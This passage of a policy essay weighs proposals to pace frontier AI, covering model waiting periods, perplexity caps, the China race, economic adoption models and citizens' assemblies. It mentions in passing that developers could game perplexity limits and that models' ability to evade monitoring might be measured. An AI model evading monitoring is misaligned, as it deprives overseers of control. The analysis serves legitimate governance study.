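| 30 days | 12.2 | 3.5 |

The wait hardly slows a company that takes a year to build each model, but it greatly slows one that takes only a month. It therefore slows development most when AI research is moving fastest. Developers would keep working with the older model during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller than the table shows.

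Lifland has put the proposals into a forecasting model. Assuming the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, these are the median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain and depend on his group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. But they are well below the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, so his plan would need a much longer wait or additional measures. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true delay is a little longer.

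The chip log that Dean and Larsen propose could show which model ran each job, so an auditor could check that a new model was not doing research too early. The threshold of "significantly greater capabilities" is harder to enforce, because a company could improve its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the delay. An engineer could also present a research problem to the new model as an ordinary request for advice.

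During this waiting period, a company could not use a model to build better ones, but it could release the model to the public. Outsiders would then have two or three months with the model before its makers could use it to build a successor. This would be better for moral learning than the current arrangement, in which a company can use a model privately before anyone else knows it exists. Still, two or three months is very little time to learn how a model affects people.

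### Measuring how far AI has come

Altman and Brockman's limits require some way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge amount of writing. For each word or part of a word, the model gives a probability p to what actually comes next. Then

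loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 and a loss of 2.30. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

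*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several problems that Pachocki recognised. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it does not correspond to any particular danger, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also does not measure improvements made after pretraining.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's figures in return, but concentrates on that last problem. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower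 loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily evade the limit by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose that one word in 200 contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give such words a probability of one in a billion. The model's perplexity would rise from 10 to about 11, but it could still write code or plan experiments as well as before.

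A limit that companies obeyed could cause trouble too, because they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier way to improve a model. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants people to track AI's share of the work of building new models and whether monitoring is improving.

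Kaplan works for a rival of OpenAI, but the OpenAI models he uses as examples support his point well. Several measures would be harder to cheat than one, but they would leave more room for argument about whether a company had crossed the line. They would therefore lose some of the simplicity that made the 14-day rule for embryos easy to enforce.

### What a stock exchange does with 350 microseconds

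A very short delay can sometimes remove the reward for being first. The same American shares trade on many exchanges, and when a price changes on one, a trader with a fast connection can reach another before the price there adjusts. Suppose an investor's order is waiting to buy at the market's best buying price, and that price drops from $10.00 to $9.99. A trader who learns this first can sell to the investor at the old price and gain a cent a share. Such gains were worth enough that one company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New Jersey.

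The exchange IEX, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, about a third of a thousandth of a second, mostly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without this delay. By the time the fast trader's order gets through the coil, IEX has already lowered the investor's price to $9.99, so the trader has nothing to gain. The delay is too short for people buying shares for their retirement to notice.

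IEX's delay resembles Amodei's waiting period, since a fixed delay matters most to whoever is moving fastest. But IEX's delay works because the exchange updates its prices during it. If IEX also delayed the information it needs for those updates, the fastest trader would still win. Similarly, if every AI developer waits 75 days, the leader is still ahead at the end and still has a reason to race.

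AI differs from share trading in other ways. Being a few microseconds faster than another trader does little for anyone else, whereas an AI model that arrives earlier may help someone find a drug sooner. IEX knows how long its computers need to update a price, but nobody knows how long people need to form a norm. Every order must also pass through the coil to reach IEX's customers, while AI has no single entrance because each company can train models in its own data centres. Even in share trading, most orders go to exchanges without the delay. A rival, NYSE American, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later.

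Fixed release dates would come closer to removing the reward for speed. If companies could release new frontier models only on 1 March and 1 September, a company that finished a model in May could release it no sooner than a rival that finished in August, so it could spend the summer on testing. But at the end of August, a company's staff would be under great pressure to cut corners, because missing the date by a day would delay its release by six months.

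### China

Many opponents of delay argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them. Amodei shares part of this worry and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it negotiates with China on safety.

Supporters of a slowdown reply that America has time to spare. Westover puts its lead at several months and thinks it is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If the United States leads by L months and slows down by D months, and China slows by s months for each American month, then

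remaining lead = L − D × (1 − s)

If the United States leads by six months, a three-month delay leaves it three months ahead even if China does not slow at all. A one-year delay uses up the whole lead unless China is also delayed by more than six months. The objection is therefore weak against a single short delay but strong against a year-long one, unless China agrees to slow down or depends heavily on American progress. Nobody has measured how much an American delay would slow China, and China could reduce that effect by relying less on American models.

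### Lost benefits and the interests of large companies

Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. If AI eventually leads to a cure for a disease that kills 10,000 people a year, finding it three months later means about 2,500 more deaths. Those who want a delay therefore have to argue that it will prevent greater harm.

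How much people would lose from a delay depends on its kind. A limit on research computing would leave more chips for customers, so people might get more out of existing models while they waited for better ones. Leicht argues that slowing down could even protect the technology's benefits in the long run. If AI advances fast enough to frighten politicians, they may take it away from the companies altogether, which would delay a cure by much more than three months.

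Critics also suspect the companies' motives. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the leading companies may sincerely want to pace AI, but argues that doing so would also be in their strategic interest because it would give them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advances in their models create. For instance, a company whose models improve faster than its customers can put them to use may lose little by slowing down.

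Some limits would favour large companies. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for research and rent out most of the rest. A newcomer with 100,000 chips and few customers could use only 15,000 for research and would have to leave many of the others idle. A rule that applied only to the most advanced developers would avoid this problem. Amodei's waiting period seems less likely to have it, because it restricts only companies with significantly better models.

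Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company trying to use regulation as a shield would more likely ask for the opposite. Amodei may still have self-interested motives, but the details of a rule are better evidence of whom it serves than its proposer's motives are.

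### Are the plans too weak?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Westover, thinks the companies' proposals do not go nearly far enough. Lifland argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

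Westover suggests that, until there is an agreement, companies might use only models at least six months old for AI research, or avoid models made after January 2026. These rules would be fairly easy to define because a model's age is simpler to check than its safety.

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Leicht also thinks stopping would be a mistake, because AI progress might later resume in worse circumstances. A pause would be hard to reverse cleanly if, for example, other countries had caught up by the time it ended. Lifland replies that the companies' milder plans leave the largest risk in place, and by his own estimates the 60 to 90 days would postpone that risk by only a few months.

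Which side is right about safety depends mostly on how hard it is to make very capable AI safe, and neither side can yet prove its view. It is easier to compare the proposed delays with the time moral learning takes. Doctors took fifteen years to agree on brain death, so neither five months nor the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain would settle a question of that kind. A year could be long enough to settle a narrower question, such as what a company must tell parents about a child's conversations with a chatbot.

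### When governments delay the rules

Governments can also postpone the rules for a technology without pausing the technology. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, including software used to choose between job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the amendment moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

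A practical reason for the change was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, which made the rule hard for companies to follow. The extra time may produce better standards. But employers can meanwhile keep using the software and building their hiring around it, which may make the rule harder to apply when it takes effect. If hiring software unfairly rejects someone in the summer of 2027, that person can still rely on the EU's existing discrimination and data protection laws, but not on the duties that legislators wrote for such cases.

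## Would extra time lead to better public deliberation?

Slowing AI development would give engineers time to make systems safer. The public could also use the time to decide what it wants from AI, but only if somebody organises the discussion. Britain kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of commercial farming for years and spent about six weeks of that time on a national debate. In Ireland, 99 people chosen by lot began discussing abortion about a year and a half before the referendum on it, and voters decided much as the 99 had advised.

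### Time for engineers and time for the public

Engineers can do much of their safety work in private, as long as they have the model, enough computing power and skilled colleagues. If a company keeps a finished model in-house for six months, its engineers may learn a great deal from it while parents and teachers learn nothing.

The 2026 proposals would mainly give engineers more time. Amodei describes pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so. None of his three steps creates a way for the public to take part. Pachocki's milestones likewise concern how well developers understand and monitor their models.

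This emphasis is reasonable if the main danger is that people will lose control of AI, since the public gains little from deciding carefully what it wants if AI systems ignore instructions. But even if chatbots always followed instructions, parents would still wonder whether a ten-year-old should have one as a friend.

### Would a delay postpone the learning?

The most serious objection to giving the public more time is that people learn about a technology by using it, so if they get it later, they may just learn about it later. The economist Joshua Gans models this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a society chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ, AI is harmful, and full use also does damage d, which is greater than b.

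If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of society that uses it. A society that doesn't use AI at all therefore learns nothing. If people can give AI up once they know it is harmful, and the second period matters as much as the first, the expected value of full use from the start is

(b − μd) + (1 − μ)b

The first part is society's expected net benefit from the first period. The second is the benefit of continuing, which society gets only if AI turns out to be harmless. Suppose that b is 1 and d is 3. Without a chance to learn, society should use AI only if the probability of harm is below one in three. With learning, it should use AI if the probability is up to one in two, because finding out whether AI is harmful can justify an expected loss in the first period.

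The answer changes if people can't give AI up. For the same benefit and damage, Gans's assumptions give these results:

| Probability that AI is harmful | Best first-period use if people can give it up | Best first-period use if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone | Everyone |
| 30% | Everyone | 58% of society |
| 35% | Everyone | 46% of society |
| 40% | Everyone | Nobody |
| 60% | Nobody | Nobody |

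When a mistake would be permanent and the risk is moderate, the best policy is a partial trial, in which some people use AI and the rest wait to see how it affects those users.

Gans's model gives a good reason to doubt that a society can prepare for a technology just by waiting. It fits the home pregnancy test, since women's use of the test did more than discussion to settle doctors' fears. The model works less well for harms that take a long time to appear. In the model, a period without bad news is a reason for confidence, but millions of people smoked for decades, and many became addicted, before researchers had strong evidence that cigarettes caused cancer.

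### When slower adoption pays

Two other economists, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's power, so a more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it.

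A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (value of what is lost if the sector is stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which a danger would become apparent, and η is the chance that the sector can't go back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so it makes sense for sectors to switch gradually, starting with those where the possible damage is smallest.

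In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a danger would take an average of 20 years to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back to the old one, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology fully if its output grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

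A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would be large, because the faster growth it brings would make that disaster more damaging. Faster growth also puts most of the technology's benefits far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too soon because they count only the harm to themselves. A social media company might profit from AI that floods its site with disinformation, even if the effect on democracy were terrible. This result holds without competition, since each sector in the model has only one firm, so ending the race between developers would not be enough to slow adoption to the best pace.

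The model's weak point is its assumption of what Gans calls "lab learning", in which people become better informed as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the first version of the numerical example, the formula implies that no sector should use the technology for about 18 years, partly because it starts out no better than the old one. Society would still grow more confident about the technology during those years.

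Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can recognise many misuses without wide adoption, and they leave learning from early use to later research. Their assumption is realistic for some dangers. For example, testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into a bank's computers. But they can't find out there what happens to a school when most of its pupils confide in chatbots, so Gans's assumption suits that question better.

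Both models favour limited use when a mistake would be hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with little potential for harm may use the technology freely while the others wait until a set date. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if students are clearly learning less. A government could let a few schools use chatbots first and compare them with the rest.

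### Can people keep learning while AI improves more slowly?

Gans and his opponents disagree about how many people should use AI. Most of the 2026 proposals would instead slow improvements to the best models and leave existing ones in use. People could therefore keep learning from ChatGPT or Claude during the slowdown, which answers much of Gans's objection.

A slowdown would also keep researchers' findings relevant for longer. Suppose researchers follow a group of pupils who use AI models through a nine-month school year. If developers need 90 days to build each new generation of models, about three generations will appear before the study ends. If developers must also wait 75 days between generations, fewer than two will appear. The findings would then be about models much closer to the ones the next year's pupils were using.

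Extra time would help public deliberation most on questions that current models already raise. People can learn from today's AI companions what it is like for a teenager to depend on one, but they can't learn much about living with a companion that has remembered every conversation since its user was four, because no child has had one.

Widespread use also keeps creating habits and business interests during a slowdown. Three more years with today's AI companions would produce better evidence about them, but many more families would also find them hard to give up. Slower capability growth gives society time before the next problem arrives, but for technology already on people's phones, society would also need partial trials or restrictions on use.

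### How Ireland decided on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out nearly all abortions. Politicians saw the subject as a political risk, and in 2016 parliament referred it to a citizens' assembly, a group chosen at random to reflect the population.

The assembly had 99 members and a chairperson appointed by the government. It spent five weekends on the amendment, ending in April 2017. Members heard from 25 experts and reviewed 300 submissions, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*. The Journal reports that 87% of members voted against keeping the amendment in full. Involve's *Citizens’ Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* adds that they recommended allowing abortion without restrictions up to certain stages of pregnancy.

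The assembly's role was advisory. A committee from both houses of parliament examined its report and, in December 2017, recommended a referendum, according to the Council of Europe. The following May, 66% of voters chose to let parliament legislate for abortion.

The assembly shows that ordinary people can handle a bitter moral question in a few months, but not that a few months are enough to learn about a new one. Ireland had argued about abortion for 35 years, through court cases and earlier referendums, and thousands of Irish women had travelled to England to end pregnancies. The members could draw on that experience. By 2016, Ireland's main problem was that politicians did not want to act on what people had learned.

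Voters did not accept everything such bodies proposed. An earlier convention of citizens and politicians had recommended several constitutional changes, two of which went to a vote in May 2015. Same-sex marriage passed with 62% of the vote, according to Carnegie UK's *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland* (2026), but a proposal to lower the minimum age for the president lost by almost three to one.

### Britain's debate on GM crops

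In 2003 the British government organised a very different discussion, a national debate on GM food called "GM Nation?". Public worry had helped bring about an extended moratorium on growing GM crops commercially, and the government needed a policy for when it ended. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes six regional events followed by 400 to 700 local meetings, which anyone could attend. People sent in about 37,000 feedback forms.

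The organisers had to fight for time and money. The debate opened on 3 June, and the public meetings lasted about six weeks. In a recording from The Open University, the organisers recall getting the budget doubled, and the final figure was £500,000. Michael Meacher, environment minister until that year, says in the same recording that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate." According to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, a minister told the House of Commons that there was no need for a formal debate "with no end", and an MP then said that the public wanted longer.

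Just over half of the people in the open debate wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. But people with strong opinions are the most likely to attend public meetings, so the organisers also formed ten discussion groups of people who had not been involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. These people were less certain and preferred delay to a permanent ban. By their second meeting they had learned something about GM technology, and were more convinced that it could bring medical benefits but also more worried about its risks.

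An independent evaluation confirmed that concern about GM was widespread, but its director, Nick Pidgeon, said that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate suggested, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). A committee of MPs called the debate "an opportunity missed" and said it had too little money and too tight a deadline.

In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize. FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004) reports that campaigners thought the government had ignored the debate. The company that owned the maize withdrew it within weeks and blamed the government's conditions. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004) explains that ministers had opposed two other GM crops because farm trials showed that the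 weedkillers used with them did more harm to wildlife than conventional ones.

The farm trials seem to have affected policy more than the 37,000 forms did. They were a good example of limited use because they produced evidence about GM crops without committing the whole countryside to growing them. They also answered a specific question that the government had agreed to act on. The debate had no agreed connection to the decision, and the Open University says this made participants cynical about the debate's purpose.

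### How often governments listen

Nobody has a complete record of what governments do with citizens' advice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collected nearly 300 examples of organised deliberation for a 2020 report, but knew what followed in only 55. In about three-quarters of those, the authorities carried out more than half the recommendations, and in about one in ten they carried out none. The true rate of implementation may well be lower, because governments are more likely to publicise advice they took.

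Many of these exercises concerned local matters such as planning. National governments may find it harder to accept advice that threatens powerful interests. France's citizens' convention on climate brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" but then rejected or weakened many of them. The members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their work into account.

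### What AI companies have asked the public

Most of the large consultations on AI so far have come from the companies that build it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised one of them, reviews several in her Noema magazine essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She reports that Meta's largest gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 for small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people.

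In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. They trained a model on the answers, and in some areas it was less biased than Anthropic's standard model. The same year, OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of collecting public input. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

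These exercises show that a company can reach a huge number of people quickly, but they had much less effect on what the companies did. Landemore points out that when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a small internal team had written it, with advice from a few outside experts and from the model. She says that OpenAI's programme never came close to what the company's reach could support.

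An interview also differs from deliberation, because a person can tell Claude what she hopes to use it for without hearing from anyone who disagrees. And a company that runs a consultation chooses the question, and is unlikely to ask whether it should release its next model at all.

### Who should set the pace?

Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has said he "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries," as quoted by Democracy Without Borders. This view has some merit, since the companies know more about their models than anyone else and can act within days.

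Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against leaving the decision to company heads. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He expects the company to break any promise that threatens its business. He also doubts Amodei's comparison between evaluators working inside AI companies and supervisors working inside banks. The government requires banks to have supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers they sit beside may also soon apply for jobs at the company.

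Karpf is right that monitoring without legal force is weak, but he is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei called for rules under which a model's release would be "blocked or reversed" if it failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Still, a company head who helps write the rules can leave out questions he would rather not face.

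Landemore wants a global citizens' assembly that is independent of the companies and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. The hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter leaves to chase a hare, a smaller but surer meal, only when he stops trusting the others. Each hunter does best by doing what the others do, as does each of the two developers when the penalty for rushing is moderate.

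Landemore and Tang think the same is true of the United States and China, and that trust between them requires verification and a witness both sides believe. Evaluators chosen by an American company could not be that witness for the Chinese government.

The stag hunt comparison holds only if everyone prefers waiting together to racing. A government that thinks winning the AI race would let it dominate the world may race even when it trusts its rival to wait. President Trump seemed to take this view in September when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins." An assembly could express what people around the world want, but it couldn't inspect a data centre or make a government obey.

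In her earlier essay, Landemore also admits that there may not be enough time for such an assembly. She proposes starting with a quick worldwide consultation through chatbots, followed by live online discussions, and then by local and national assemblies leading up to a global one. Each stage could correct the one before. She acknowledges that the chatbots might distort the opinions they collect. An investigation by The Economist found that leading models often express values more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. The slower stages would deal with this problem better, and a delay would make those stages possible.

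She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. Similar influence would be a fine achievement in the long term, but it would come too late for a decision due next spring.

Unlike companies or citizens' assemblies, elected legislatures can pass laws, pay for inspectors and force companies to hand over documents. Voters can also remove legislators, while members of a citizens' assembly answer to nobody after it ends. In Ireland, the assembly's advice mattered because parliament took it up and voters made the final decision. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research also began as a committee's compromise and needed a vote in Parliament to become law.

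But elected politicians may not deliberate or follow public opinion. In 2004, an MP complained that the House of Commons was debating GM crops without a proper vote, long after the government had made its initial decision (Hansard, 2004). In the United States, the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, even though multiple polls find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast (Hendrix, 2026). Legislatures are also slow, although this matters less if a delay lasts until they have voted.

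Citizens' assemblies should probably share the work with other institutions. *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide*, a post on an online forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure or responding to an emergency, but they can agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. A legislature could then turn an assembly's advice into law, and evaluators with legal powers could check that companies follow it.

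Even a good assembly can't form a norm for everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers' attention to groups that meet briefly, and favours studying the lasting publics that shape how people behave together. Five weekends in the Irish assembly changed the minds of some of its 99 members, but most voters did not take part. They argued with their families and neighbours during the referendum campaign, and found out what other people thought.

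### What a delay would need

A delay is more likely to produce public deliberation if it comes with a question, a forum, a deadline and some power over the outcome. Ireland had all four, but Britain's GM debate had only some.

| | Question | Forum | Deadline | Power over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly | What to do about one clause of the constitution | 99 people chosen by lot | Several months | Advice to parliament, then a referendum |
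| "GM Nation?" | What people thought about GM | Meetings open to anyone | About six weeks | No agreed link to policy |
| Anthropic's 2023 exercise | What principles a model should follow | About 1,000 Americans | Set by the company | One trained model |
| A 60 to 90 day wait between AI models | None for the public | None | 60 to 90 days | None |

Public deliberation needs a question narrow enough for people to answer. "How fast should AI develop?" is too broad, because people could agree on "more slowly" and still disagree about every case. An assembly could decide whether companies may offer AI companions to children under 13, and what evidence companies must provide first.

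The forum needs people who are not self-selected, along with those who have the most to lose. Children could not easily sit in an ordinary assembly, for example, but members could hear from teenagers who had used AI companions and from parents who had tried to take the companions away. Members also need information that only the companies have, such as how long children talk to the chatbots and what they talk about. A law could require companies to provide it in a form that protects the children's privacy.

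A deadline stops a discussion from becoming an excuse to do nothing, but it has to leave enough time for the discussion. A 90-day wait would have run out roughly halfway through the Irish assembly's work on abortion. A year would have covered the assembly but not the referendum. Recruiting members and preparing evidence take further months, although a government can do this work before a delay begins.

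Much of the deliberation could start now, without slowing AI down. For example, an assembly could discuss the AI companions that children already use. A delay is useful when a company would otherwise release a new system before the public had finished discussing it. Lawmakers could therefore ban companies from offering a new kind of companion to children until an assembly had reported and the legislature had voted. The ban would expire on a set date if the legislature had not acted. Companies would then have a reason to want the discussion to finish, and little to gain from rushing the release.
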